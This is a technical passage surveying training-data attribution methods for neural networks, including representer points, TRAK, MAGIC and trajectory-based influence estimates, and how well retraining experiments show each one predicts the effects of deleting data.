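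If, for example, 5,000 training images of dogs contribute an average of 0.002 each to the "dog" score, they contribute 10 in total. Five images that each contribute three times the average add up to 0.03, or 0.3% of that total. Showing a user those five images would suggest that they determined the score, even though replacing them would hardly change it.

Training images from other classes also affect a class's score. Engel and colleagues describe a photograph of an inflatable boat that the network misclassified as a frog. In the trace-kernel surrogate, the training images of cats made the largest positive contribution to any class, but images from the other classes subtracted so much from the "cat" score that "frog" scored higher. A list of the most similar images would not show these negative contributions.

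The spread is partly a result of the kernel, however. Without the division that turns the trace kernel into a cosine, the middle half of the contributions covered a much narrower range. The loss also affects how many examples contribute. Yolcu and colleagues explain a network by refitting its last layer as a support vector machine, which gives zero weight to every example it classifies correctly by more than the margin. They justify this choice with theorems showing that gradient descent on some networks tends towards the same kind of solution. Their explanations use few examples by design, and a setting controls how few. So neither result shows whether the network itself relies on many examples or few.

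Limiting an explanation to a few examples can reduce its agreement with the network. In *Training Deep Models to Be Explained with Fewer Examples*, Iwata and Yoshikawa (2021) measured how often a network and its last-layer surrogate gave the same class to a test input. Agreement was low when they explained an already trained network with few examples. Predicting with the surrogate itself gives perfect agreement, but with few examples it was less accurate.

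Iwata and Yoshikawa train the network and the surrogate together, with one penalty for disagreement between them and another for using many examples. On four small datasets, this increased agreement and kept accuracy close to that of an ordinary network. Joint training produces a different network, so it can't help explain an existing one. They also point out that a user can check agreement for any single prediction without knowing the correct label. If the two models give different classes, the user knows to discard the explanation.

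### The experiments with representer points

Yeh and colleagues tested representer points on a VGG-16 image classifier, using CIFAR-10. After refitting the last layer with λ = 0.001, they compared the softmax outputs with those computed from the sum over training examples. The two sets of outputs had a Pearson correlation of almost 1 on both training and test images.

The result is less impressive than it looks. By the stationary-point formula, the sum equals the refitted network's output, so a correlation near 1 shows only that the optimiser came close enough to a stationary point. It does not show whether the refitted network agrees with the original. Most of the outputs were also close to 0 or 1, and the Pearson correlation is then high even for independent models.

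In their second experiment, Yeh and colleagues searched for wrong labels. They took the CIFAR-10 images of cars and horses and flipped 40% of the labels, which reduced test accuracy to 55%. A simulated user then checked the training images in order of the size of their representer weights, corrected any wrong labels and retrained the model. The researchers compared this order with one based on influence functions, which estimate how much the loss on a test input would change without a given training example. Checking in either order found about the same number of wrong labels, and many more than checking in random order, but the representer order led to higher accuracy.

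The model in this experiment was logistic regression, not a deep network. Its features are fixed and its penalty is a squared norm, so the classical Representer Theorem applies in full. The experiment doesn't test the kernel either. As we saw earlier, an example's weight for its own label is (1 − p)/(2λn), where p is the probability the model gives to that label, and the example's loss is −log p. Both grow as p falls, so sorting by weight gives the same order as sorting by loss, which doesn't require a kernel explanation. Yolcu and colleagues also search for wrong labels, but they rank the training images by their total attribution over the test set, so the kernel does affect the order.

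One of Yeh and colleagues' examples concerns a ResNet-50 that classified animals. It misclassified 15 of 181 test images of antelopes, 12 of them as deer. For all 12, the same four training images were among those that lowered the "antelope" score most. Each of the four showed antelopes with another animal, such as a zebra or an elephant, and had the other animal's label. Yeh and colleagues conclude that these labels trained the network to suppress the "antelope" score, and suggest cleaning the data or allowing several labels per image.

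This hypothesis is plausible and useful, but only retraining without those images or with better labels could confirm it. The same four images turned up every time, but this is weaker support than it seems, because the network had classified all 12 test images as deer. Sui and colleagues found that representer points rank the training images almost identically for any two test images with the same predicted class.

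### Sanity checks for similarity scores

In *Evaluation of Similarity-based Explanations*, Hanawa, Yokoi and colleagues (2020) tested similarity scores against three minimum requirements, without fitting a surrogate. They used images, text and tables of measurements.

The first requirement, which comes from earlier work by Adebayo and colleagues, is that the score should depend on what the network has learned. The test ranks the training examples by similarity to a test input, once with the trained network and once with a randomly initialised one. If the two rankings are nearly the same, the score doesn't reflect what the network learned. The second requirement is that the most similar training example should belong to the predicted class. The test for the third requirement merges the original classes at random into two large ones and trains a network to tell these apart. The most similar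 training example should then come from the same original class as the test input, so a cat should be matched with another cat even if the merged class also contains frogs.

Several of the scores use loss gradients, and for a test input these are computed with the predicted class in place of the label. The table gives average success rates for five of the 14 scores.

| Similarity score | Depends on training? | Same class | Same original class |
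|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine of loss gradients | Yes | 99.6% | 75.3% |
| Inner product of loss gradients | Yes | 70.1% | 40.3% |
| Cosine of last-layer activations | Yes | 88.8% | 63.6% |
| Inner product of last-layer activations | No | 57.9% | 28.4% |
| Influence function | Yes | 37.2% | 30.9% |

The inner product of last-layer activations, which is the kernel behind representer points, failed the first test and did badly on the other two. Hanawa and colleagues trace these poor results to a few training examples with extremely long feature vectors. For a test input whose vector has length 1, a training example with length 100 and a cosine of 0.1 scores 10, while a much better match with length 5 and a cosine of 0.9 scores only 4.5. The same few examples therefore came up repeatedly, whatever the test input. Taking the cosine removes the effect of length, and Engel and colleagues gave this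 result as one reason for using a cosine in their own kernel.

The near-perfect score on the second test is largely due to the labels, though. Hanawa and colleagues show that for a linear classifier, the cosine of two loss gradients is the cosine of the inputs multiplied by the cosine of the prediction errors. With two classes, the second factor is 1 when the labels are the same and −1 when they differ. If all inputs have positive inner products with each other, as images with positive pixel values do, the example with the most similar gradient always has the same label, even if the classifier's weights are random. The third test is harder to pass this way, and the prediction errors alone did no better than chance on it.

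Only the first of the three requirements is about faithfulness, as Hanawa and colleagues acknowledge. The other two measure whether people would find the explanation plausible. Passing the first is necessary for a mechanism match but far from sufficient, because a score can change with training without reflecting the features the network uses. Some correct kernel explanations don't meet the second requirement. In a kernel machine, a training example of a dog that closely resembles the query can be important because it lowers the "cat" score. The kernel should then give it a high similarity, and the sign of its weight reflects its class.

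### Far from the training data

All these comparisons use test inputs that resemble the training data. Two models can agree there and still behave very differently elsewhere.

In a small experiment by Courtois and colleagues, a network learned to separate points on a circle of radius 1 from points inside a disc of radius 0.5. The network's boundary was at a radius of about 0.75, in the gap between the two groups, where there were no training points. A support vector machine that used the network's final gradients as features had nearly the same boundary. The two models' outputs therefore agreed in a region without data, but the experiment used only two-dimensional data and a network with ten neurons per layer, and it tested agreement between the two groups of training points rather than beyond them.

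A second task was to decide whether the middle of a row of 64 positions lies between two marked positions. The network classified all 2,016 possible inputs correctly. Under the cosine version of the tangent kernel, the most similar inputs were those that shared exactly one marked position. This gave a clue about the mechanism, but Courtois and colleagues found it very hard to tell from the kernel how the network separated the classes.

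Their harder task was to fill in an outlined shape. A simple rule solves it by moving along each row of pixels and switching between "outside" and "inside" at each crossing of the outline. After training on 10,000 shapes, a U-Net, a common network for processing images, reached an overlap of 99.8% with the correct answers on new shapes of the same kind. On one much more convoluted shape, the overlap fell to 51%. Courtois and colleagues cite this failure in support of Domingos.

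The failure shows that the network had not learned the general rule. It isn't evidence for a kernel explanation, because computing the tangent kernel for this network would have taken too much compute. Many models unrelated to the network's kernel would also fail on a shape unlike any in the training data. A real test would fit a kernel surrogate and check whether it made the same errors on the same shapes.

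*Faithful Uncertainties in ML-Based Inverse Problems* (2026) studies a particle physics problem and builds a kernel model that could be compared with its network in this way. At chosen points in training, it takes the network's output as the starting function and the tangent kernel as the measure of similarity, then fits the model to the data to get predictions and uncertainties. Because the model starts from the network's output, the two would agree to some extent by construction.

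Adversarial inputs are a more severe test, though they stay close to the data. An attacker changes each pixel slightly, in the direction that raises the model's error fastest. Engel and colleagues trained small networks to tell the digit 1 from the digit 7, fitted support vector machines with the networks' tangent kernels, and attacked both. The kernel models were much more vulnerable than the networks, and their errors rose at a different rate as the permitted change grew. The two kinds of model also behaved differently when each was tested on inputs designed to fool the other, and on attacks built from independently trained models.

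A high τ on ordinary test images does not rule this out. Adding 0.01 sin(1000x) to a function changes its value by at most 0.01 but its slope by up to 10. Attacks exploit slopes with respect to the input, and agreement between outputs on a finite set of images barely constrains those slopes. For the same reason, a surrogate that matches the network's outputs may still be wrong about how a small change in an input would alter the network's decision.

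## Tests that retrain the network without some of its data

A kernel explanation can match a trained network's outputs and still mispredict how they would change if some training data were removed. Kernel ridge regression has a closed-form formula for that change, but for a deep network the only sure way to find it is to retrain. Researchers therefore delete part of the training set, retrain the network, and compare the actual change in its output with the change the attributions predicted.

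### Leave-one-out retraining and random seeds

The simplest test removes one training example at a time and retrains the network, which takes a lot of compute even for small models. For the *dattri* benchmark of attribution methods, Deng, Li and colleagues (2024) trained 5,000 copies of each of two small digit classifiers, leaving out a different image each time.

Training also depends on a random seed, which sets the initial parameters and the order of the data. For example, suppose a model has a single parameter θ and outputs θ for inputs of type 1 and θ² for inputs of type 2. The training set has 500 inputs of each type, with label 0 for type 1 and label 1.5 for type 2, and the loss is half the squared error. The loss has two equally good minima, θ = 1 and θ = −1, and gradient descent ends at the one with the same sign as the starting value. Deleting one type 1 example moves the minima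 to 1.0005 and −1.0005. If we retrain from the same start, the output for type 1 changes by 0.0005. If the new start has the opposite sign, the output changes by about 2, almost entirely because of the new start.

Averaging over seeds solves this in principle, but it can require training many networks. Suppose the loss on a test input varies between seeds with a standard deviation of 0.1, and deleting an example changes the average loss by 0.001. To reduce the standard error of the estimated change to half the size of the change itself, we would need 80,000 networks trained with the example and 80,000 without it.

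*MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) splits the expected squared error in predicting a retrained network's output into two parts. One is the squared gap between the prediction and the average output over seeds, which a better attribution method can reduce. The other is the variance of the output between seeds, which no function of the training data can predict. Ilyas and Engstrom remove this variance by fixing the seed, so that retraining uses the same initial parameters and data order as the original run.

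Fixing the seed also changes what the test measures. Averages over seeds describe how a new network would typically behave, whereas a fixed seed shows how this particular network would have turned out. A user who wants to explain a prediction that an existing network has made usually wants the result for that network. That result is also harder to predict, because the average can be computed from the results for each seed but does not determine any one of them.

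### The linear datamodeling score

Deleting many examples at once has larger effects, which stand out more clearly from the differences between seeds. Park, Georgiev and colleagues (2023), in *TRAK*, base their test, the linear datamodeling score, on this idea. They train networks on many random subsets of the training data. For each subset, the predicted output at a test input is the sum of the attributions of the examples in the subset. The score is Spearman's rank correlation between the predicted and actual outputs,

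ρ = 1 − 6 Σ d² / (m(m² − 1)),

where m is the number of subsets and d is the difference between a subset's predicted and actual rank. The final figure is an average over many test inputs.

Suppose four training examples, A, B, C and D, have attributions of 0.5, 0.3, 0.1 and −0.2, and we retrain the network on each pair.

| Subset | Sum of attributions | Output after retraining | Predicted rank | Actual rank |
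|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B | 0.8 | 2.0 | 1 | 2 |
| A, C | 0.6 | 2.1 | 2 | 1 |
| B, C | 0.4 | 1.5 | 3 | 3 |
| A, D | 0.3 | 1.2 | 4 | 5 |
| B, D | 0.1 | 1.3 | 5 | 4 |
| C, D | −0.1 | 0.4 | 6 | 6 |

The squared differences add up to 4, so the score is 1 − 24/210, or about 0.89. No other attributions could reach 1 here. Ranking {A, C} above {A, B} requires a larger attribution for C than for B, and ranking {A, B} above {B, C} requires a larger one for A than for C. A's attribution must then be larger than B's, but ranking {B, D} above {A, D} requires the opposite. A sum of separate attributions cannot represent how examples interact in training.

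The score ignores scale, so multiplying every attribution by ten would leave it at 0.89. It also depends mostly on the strongest examples. If outputs were additive and seeds made no difference, the score for large random subsets would be close to the ordinary correlation between the estimated and true effects of the individual examples. In that correlation, an effect ten times as far from the average counts a hundred times as much. A method can therefore score well while ranking thousands of weak examples incorrectly.

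Park and colleagues used 100 random halves of the training set and trained five networks on each half to average out some of the seed noise. With many more retrained networks, one can fit the attributions directly by regressing the output on which examples each subset contained. Ilyas and co-authors introduced this approach in 2022 under the name datamodels. Park and colleagues treat it as a near-ideal reference, but it can take tens or hundreds of thousands of training runs.

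### How TRAK works

TRAK needs far fewer networks because it replaces retraining with a formula. Statisticians have long had an accurate formula for approximating the effect of deleting one training example from a logistic regression. TRAK turns a network into a logistic regression so that this formula applies. It uses f = log(p/(1 − p)) as the output, where p is the probability of the correct class. The cross-entropy loss is then log(1 + exp(−f)), which is the loss of a logistic regression in which every label is positive.

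1. Linearise the network around its trained parameters θ*. The output becomes f(x; θ*) + ⟨∇f(x; θ*), θ − θ*⟩, which is a logistic regression with the gradients as its inputs. The corresponding kernel is the after-kernel, and the model keeps the trained network's output as its starting function.
2. Multiply each gradient by a random matrix to reduce it from millions of numbers to a list φ(x) of k numbers. As with LoRA, this random projection roughly preserves inner products.
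3. Apply the leave-one-out formula. Let Φ be the matrix with one row φ(xⱼ) for each training example. The score of example i for the input x is

 (1 − pᵢ) · φ(x)ᵀ(ΦᵀΦ)⁻¹φ(xᵢ).

Park and colleagues left out the full formula's further corrections, including a denominator much like the 1 − Hᵢᵢ of ridge regression, because they made little difference in experiments.
4. Average the results over several networks, each trained on a different random part of the data.
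5. Move every score towards zero by a fixed amount, and set any score that would cross zero to zero. Park and colleagues choose the amount that gives the best linear datamodeling score on networks they have already trained.

Before the last step, a TRAK score has nearly the same form as a representer point's contribution. Both multiply the network's error on the training example, 1 − p, by a kernel. The representer kernel uses only last-layer activations, whereas TRAK's kernel uses the gradients of every layer and includes the inverse matrix (ΦᵀΦ)⁻¹. This matrix reduces the scores of examples whose features are common in the training set, because other examples would make up for their removal. If we add an exact copy of an otherwise unusual example, each of the two scores about half what the example scored alone.

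TRAK's scores estimate deletion effects, not shares of a prediction, so by design they do not add up to the network's output.

### How TRAK and other methods scored

For ResNet-9 image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, TRAK reached a linear datamodeling score of 0.355 using 100 independently trained networks, and 0.329 using 100 checkpoints from only five training runs. In this and other tests, TRAK did about as well as datamodels while using at least a hundred times less computation. A correlation of 0.355 is modest and accounts for only about an eighth of the variation in the ranks.

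TRAK's score on these tests depends heavily on the features that networks learn in training. With a smaller projection, TRAK scored 0.100 using networks trained for one epoch and 0.308 using networks trained for 25.

Park and colleagues did not include representer points in their comparison, but Deng and colleagues did, rating each method as similar to random (0), better than random (+) or much better (++). The table includes TracIn, which adds up the inner products of gradients at several checkpoints, so it resembles a coarse version of the path kernel. The influence functions in the table use conjugate gradients, an iterative solver.

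| Method | Logistic regression, one deletion | Logistic regression, random subsets | Networks, one deletion | Networks, random subsets | Networks, finding wrong labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Representer points | + | + | 0 | 0 | + |
| TracIn | + | + | 0 | + | + |
| Cosine of gradients | + | + | 0 | + | 0 |
| Influence functions | ++ | ++ | 0 | + | + |
| TRAK | ++ | ++ | 0 | ++ | ++ |

Representer points predicted the effect of retraining less accurately than influence functions did, even for logistic regression, where the features are fixed. We would expect this, because representer points measure each training example's share of a prediction rather than the effect of deleting that example. For networks, their predictions were no better than random. They still helped to find wrong labels, but the loss alone is often enough for that task.

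The cosine of gradients shows the reverse pattern. It has some ability to predict the effect of retraining, but it cannot find wrong labels in this benchmark. The benchmark looks for them by scoring each training example against itself, and the cosine of a vector with itself is always 1, so every example gets the same score.

On three larger networks (a music generator, a text generator and an image classifier), only TRAK scored noticeably above zero, and only when averaged over several networks. The influence function computations ran out of time or memory.

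No method could predict the effect of deleting one of the small digit network's training images. Deng and colleagues consider this test less informative for non-convex models, because retraining them can end at a different solution. The failure could therefore mean either that the estimates were wrong or that the measured effects were mostly noise.

Targeted deletions can also produce a measurable effect. Park and colleagues trained CLIP models, which learn to match images with captions, and then removed the 400 training pairs (less than 0.5% of the data) that TRAK ranked highest for a given image and caption. After retraining, the similarity between that image and its caption fell by 0.36 on average. Removing the 400 pairs most similar to the target in the model's own representation lowered it by only 0.11, and removing those that TracIn ranked highest had no significant effect. So the examples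 that a network represents as most similar to the target need not be the ones its output depends on most.

### How large TRAK's errors are

TRAK makes several approximations, and a test score does not show which of them cause the errors. In *Understanding What TRAK Gets Right and Wrong*, Tong, Zou and colleagues (2026) derive the size of the error from each one. They define the true influence of an example as the change in the model's output when we delete the example and minimise the loss again. They then consider two extreme cases, where the test input is either the training example itself or independent of the training data.

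The sizes depend on n, the number of training examples, and on B, the length of the true parameter vector in the model that generated the data. Tong and colleagues expect B to be much larger than 1 in large models. The table leaves out constants and slowly growing factors.

| Quantity | Test input is the training example | Test input is independent |
|---|---|---|
| True influence | B²/n | B/n |
| Error from linearising | up to B²/n | up to B/n |
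| Error from the leave-one-out formula | up to B²/n^1.5 | up to B/n^1.5 |
| Score after projecting from d to k dimensions | at least (k/d) · B²/n | at most √(k/d) · B/n |

The leave-one-out formula is very accurate because its error shrinks faster than the influence as the dataset grows. The linearisation error, however, can be as large as the influence, and adding data does not reduce it relative to the influence.

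This can happen in the one-parameter model. With 1,000 training examples, deleting a type 1 example raised θ from 1 to 1.0005. If we linearise the model at θ = 1, the type 2 output θ² becomes 1 + 2(θ − 1). The linearised model has the same minimum on the full dataset, but after the deletion its minimum is at 1.0004, so the estimated influence is 20% too small. With a million examples, both the influence and the estimate would be a thousand times smaller, so the estimate would still be 20% too small.

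This happens because the linearised model has the wrong curvature. How far the parameters move after a deletion depends on the second derivative of the total loss, which is 2,000 for the original model and 2,500 for the linearised one. For each example, linearising removes a term from this second derivative: the second derivative of the network's output multiplied by the derivative of the loss with respect to that output. If the model fits every example exactly under squared error, these terms are already zero, so removing them causes no error.

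Projection, by contrast, shrinks an example's score for itself more than its scores for unrelated inputs. Without the factor 1 − pᵢ, an example's score for itself is φ(xᵢ)ᵀ(ΦᵀΦ)⁻¹φ(xᵢ). These scores add up to exactly k over the training set, so they average k/n, compared with d/n without projection, where d is the number of parameters. For an independent input x, the squares of the n scores add up to φ(x)ᵀ(ΦᵀΦ)⁻¹φ(x), which is about k/n, so a typical score is about √k/n. Projection therefore multiplies the average score of an example for itself by k/d, and a typical score for an unrelated input by about √(k/d). With n = 10,000 and d = 2,500, an example's score for itself is about 50 times a typical score for an unrelated input before projection, and about 10 times after projection to k = 100.

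Strong influences can therefore stand out even though both kinds of score are inaccurate. An example's influence on itself is larger by a factor of about B. Linearising preserves that gap, and so does projection if k is much larger than d/B². Tong and colleagues checked this in a simulation with three classes and 200 parameters, comparing weak influences in the first case (the 5th percentile) with strong ones in the second (the 95th percentile).

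| Estimate | Weak influence on itself | Strong influence on an unrelated input | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| True influence | 0.111 | 0.067 | 1.66 |
| After linearising | 0.180 | 0.121 | 1.49 |
| With the leave-one-out formula | 0.180 | 0.121 | 1.49 |
| Projected to 150 dimensions | 0.135 | 0.096 | 1.42 |
| Projected to 50 dimensions | 0.042 | 0.047 | 0.89 |
| Projected to 20 dimensions | 0.012 | 0.029 | 0.42 |

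Linearising made the influences 60% to 80% too large but mostly kept them in order. With 50 dimensions or fewer, the two groups overlapped, and the correlation with the true influences dropped quickly as k fell. Averaging the complete scores of M models relaxes the condition: M times k must then be much larger than d/B². TRAK averages the errors 1 − pᵢ separately from the rest of the formula, which biases the size of the scores, and adding models does not remove this bias. The final thresholding step can make the strong scores stand out more, but it cannot restore their exact sizes or order.

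TRAK's list of the most influential examples can be useful even if the order within the list is unreliable, but only if some examples are much more influential than the rest. If a prediction depends a little on each of thousands of examples, there are few strong influences to separate from weak ones.

The main theorems assume fewer parameters than training examples and a well-behaved loss with a suitable minimum. Most deep networks break the first assumption. The ResNet-9 in Deng and colleagues' benchmark, for example, had 4.83 million parameters and 5,000 training images. With more parameters than examples, the matrix in the formula has no inverse unless we project the gradients, which also saves computation, or add a penalty. Tong and colleagues outline a version with a ridge penalty for this case but have not extended all their theorems to it. Their experiments on CIFAR-10 showed a similar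 pattern of errors.

### What influence estimates approximate

Tong and colleagues define the true influence by minimising the loss again, and classical influence functions estimate how the minimum moves when an example gets slightly less weight. But when a deep network is retrained, training may stop before reaching any minimum, and the new run may end somewhere else. Ilyas and Engstrom note that the usual approximations may have a different meaning outside convex problems, and they cite a 2022 paper by Bae and co-authors on what influence functions compute.

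The formula itself shows one such meaning. In practice, the curvature matrix usually contains only products of gradients, plus a small multiple of the identity matrix that makes it invertible. The estimated parameter change δ is then the exact minimiser of

½ Σⱼ cⱼ⟨∇f(xⱼ), δ⟩² + (λ/2)‖δ‖² − ⟨∇ℓᵢ, δ⟩,

where cⱼ is the curvature of example j's loss with respect to the output, and ∇ℓᵢ is the loss gradient of the deleted example. The first term penalises changes to the network's outputs on its training data, the second penalises moving far from the trained parameters, and the third rewards a higher loss on the deleted example. So the formula finds a small adjustment that makes the existing network fit example i less well while changing little else.

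The formula estimates how a trained network's current solution shifts when one example is removed, which can be useful for tasks such as removing the network's knowledge of that example. Retraining from scratch can reach a different solution altogether. In the one-parameter model, the formula can describe the move from 1 to about 1.0005, but never the jump to −1.0005 from another start. A method has to account for the training run to predict its outcome, so a poor leave-one-out score doesn't prove that someone computed the estimate badly.

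### Following the training path

Trajectory-based attribution does this by following the effect of a deletion through the steps that come after it. Suppose example i took part in step s of plain gradient descent. If we leave it out of that step and repeat the rest of the run with the same batches, the loss on an input x rises by approximately

ηₛ ∇ℓ(x; θ_T)ᵀ (I − η_{T−1}H_{T−1}) … (I − η_{s+1}H_{s+1}) ∇ℓ(xᵢ; θₛ),

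apart from a factor for the batch size. Here ηₜ is the learning rate at step t, Hₜ is the matrix of second derivatives of the batch loss, and T is the number of steps. The product in the middle describes how later training enlarges, shrinks or rotates the initial change in the parameters.

Path kernels lack this product, so in the earlier model f(x) = θ with labels 0 and 2, the contributions kept growing even though deleting either example would change the output by only 1. In the trajectory formula, with a learning rate of 0.1, each later step multiplies an earlier change by 0.8, so the second example's contributions add up to 0.5 however long training continues. This is half the true effect, because the formula assumes a small change and deleting one of two examples is a large one.

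In *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026) divide the errors of these methods into three groups. Some errors arise because the formula describes a different training procedure from the one used. Others come from assuming that changes are small. The rest come from rounding and other hardware effects, which were minor in their experiments.

The largest error in the first group came from the optimiser. Existing formulas assume plain gradient descent, but most developers of large models use AdamW, a version of Adam with weight decay. AdamW keeps running averages of past gradients and their squares, so deleting an example also changes how the optimiser scales later steps. Deng and colleagues derived a formula, AdamW-influence, that tracks these averages. They then repeated the recorded runs with individual examples deleted and compared the effects with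 the predictions. The table gives the rank correlations for the highest and lowest learning rates in each setting.

| Model and data | Learning rate | Formula for plain gradient descent | AdamW-influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, digits | 10⁻³ | 0.075 | 0.205 |
| Fully connected, digits | 10⁻⁵ | 0.715 | 0.786 |
| Convolutional, digits | 10⁻³ | 0.015 | 0.090 |
| Convolutional, digits | 10⁻⁵ | 0.526 | 0.791 |
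| GPT-2, encyclopedia text | 10⁻⁴ | 0.372 | 0.734 |
| GPT-2, encyclopedia text | 10⁻⁵ | 0.480 | 0.842 |
| Llama 3.2-1B, instructions | 6 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.156 | 0.276 |
| Llama 3.2-1B, instructions | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.330 | 0.665 |

AdamW-influence was better in every case, but the learning rate mattered at least as much for the digit networks. Large steps take the parameters further from the path around which the formula linearises, and the errors accumulate over the remaining steps. Attribution was therefore more accurate for examples used late in training. For examples used just before the end, the correlation within a batch was nearly perfect at all three learning rates tested on the digit networks.

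These results help interpret the earlier failures on single deletions. Repeating the run with the same seed makes the effect of one image measurable, and a formula can then predict it quite well, at least for a small learning rate. But very small steps change a network less, and developers choose learning rates for accuracy, not ease of attribution. The digit network's correlation of 0.786 did not hold when the same network was trained with steps a hundred times larger, which gave 0.205.

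Deng and colleagues also derive a way to estimate, without retraining, the error in the predicted parameter change for each training example. On the digit networks, the estimates had a rank correlation of between 0.83 and 0.89 with the actual errors. A user could therefore identify some of the attributions that are likely to be wrong.

### Differentiating through the whole run

Ilyas and Engstrom's method, MAGIC, calculates the derivative of the final output with respect to each example's weight in training, without approximating the curvature. It starts from the gradient of the test loss at the end of training and works backwards one step at a time. At each step it calculates how the weights of the examples in that batch affected the result, then carries the gradient back to the previous state of the optimiser. To predict the effect of deleting examples, it multiplies each derivative by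 the change in that example's weight and adds up the products. For the one-parameter model, this gives the correct 0.0005, whereas linearising the trained model gives 0.0004.

Ilyas and Engstrom fixed the seed, deleted random 1% subsets of the training data, and compared the predicted and actual losses. For a ResNet-9 on CIFAR-10, MAGIC's linear datamodeling score was 0.96, while the existing methods they tested, TRAK and EK-FAC (an influence function with an efficient approximation to the curvature), reached about 0.25. MAGIC also predicted the size of the changes in loss almost exactly, whereas the other two methods' predictions were not of the right order of magnitude.

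Part of this gap arises because Park and colleagues designed TRAK to predict an average over seeds, and here it had to predict individual runs. But seeds cannot account for MAGIC's result, which shows that the effects of small deletions on a particular network are almost perfectly predictable and nearly additive. Most of the information TRAK lacks is in the training run.

MAGIC takes a lot of computation to explain many predictions because its running time grows in proportion to the number of test inputs. Each input takes three to five times as much computation as training the network, or about 15 minutes on one GPU for the CIFAR-10 classifier. MAGIC is much faster than TRAK or EK-FAC for a single input, but their running times barely increase with more inputs.

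MAGIC also requires smooth training: a small change in an example's weight must not change the result erratically. Many standard training procedures fail this condition, and adapting them can take work. A simple remedy is to train normally for a few hundred steps and apply MAGIC only to the rest of the run, but the attributions then leave out the effect of the earliest data. MAGIC also becomes less accurate as the deleted share of the data grows towards 20%, because the examples' effects no longer add up.

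MAGIC, the method with the best counterfactual accuracy in these tests, is not a kernel explanation. With plain gradient descent, each MAGIC score is a sum of inner products between a training example's gradient and a vector propagated back from the test input. The training example and the test input have different roles, so swapping them would change the score. MAGIC therefore does not express a prediction as a weighted sum of similarities.

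### Counterfactual tests on language models

A language model's answer may depend less on the training texts that state the relevant fact than people often assume. Park and colleagues tested this with mT5-small, a model with 300 million parameters, which they fine-tuned on short texts annotated with the facts they expressed. BM25, a standard search method based on shared words, was much better than TRAK at finding the texts that stated a given fact. But when they removed the texts that TRAK ranked highest and fine-tuned again, accuracy on the chosen questions fell by 34%, compared with 10% for the texts that BM25 ranked highest and 12% for all the texts annotated as stating the facts.

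The model may have combined facts from several texts, or learned from their wording that a person from Korea is "Korean". Errors in the annotations could also have contributed. In any case, a text can support an answer without having caused the model to give it, so human judgements of relevance are a poor test of counterfactual accuracy.

More recent tests use larger models and fixed seeds. Ilyas and Engstrom used LoRA to fine-tune Gemma-2B, a model with about two billion parameters, on instructions. When they removed random 1% subsets of the training data, MAGIC scored 0.97, while TRAK and EK-FAC did no better than random guessing.

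Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *dattri-LLM*, continued the pretraining of GPT-2, Qwen2.5-1.5B and OLMo-3-7B on 512 short sequences, then repeated each model's run 50 times, leaving out a different sequence each time. To measure such small effects, they used high-precision arithmetic and switched off dropout, which randomly disables units during training. On GPT-2, the correlation between predicted and measured changes was 0.845 for AdamW-influence and 0.833 for MAGIC. AdamW-influence took less time, but a difference of 0.012 with only 50 deleted sequences is too small to rank the two methods by accuracy.

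The training runs were short, since 512 sequences in batches of 32 take only 16 steps. Deng and colleagues' 2026 results suggest that short runs are the easiest to attribute. Like kernel models of fine-tuning, these experiments leave out the original pretraining texts, and retraining a modern language model from scratch for each deletion would take far too much compute.

Liu and colleagues also ran simpler attribution methods on models with up to 110 billion parameters, but they measured speed and memory use, not whether the scores predicted the effects of retraining. For now, the evidence that attribution is accurate in large language models comes mainly from short fine-tuning runs on much smaller models.

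### Kernels that compare sets of training tasks

Some retraining studies also use kernels, but for a very different purpose. *Efficient Estimation of Kernel Surrogate Models for Task Attribution* studies how a model's performance depends on which tasks it is trained on. Each choice of tasks is written as a list of zeros and ones, and a surrogate model uses that list to predict the loss on a target task. The surrogate's Gaussian kernel measures how similar two such lists are.

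The kernel is meant to capture interactions that additive scores miss. Suppose the loss is 1 if training includes exactly one of two tasks, and 0 if it includes both or neither. The best additive prediction is 0.5 in all four cases, so each task appears to have no effect. A Gaussian kernel can fit all four values. In experiments with several kinds of model, kernel surrogates had a 25% higher correlation with leave-one-out results than linear surrogates and influence functions did. On the language model Qwen3-8B, they improved attribution accuracy by 18%.

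When interactions are weak, the linear surrogate is enough, and the paper proves that the surrogate's coefficients then approximate influence functions. In a small classification experiment, the effects of leaving out individual training examples had a correlation of 0.98 with the linear surrogate and 0.97 with influence functions.

The classical Representer Theorem applies directly to the kernel surrogate because fitting it is kernel ridge regression. The weighted sum is over the sets of tasks used to fit the surrogate, so it can help a developer decide which tasks to include, but it does not show which training examples a particular prediction depends on.
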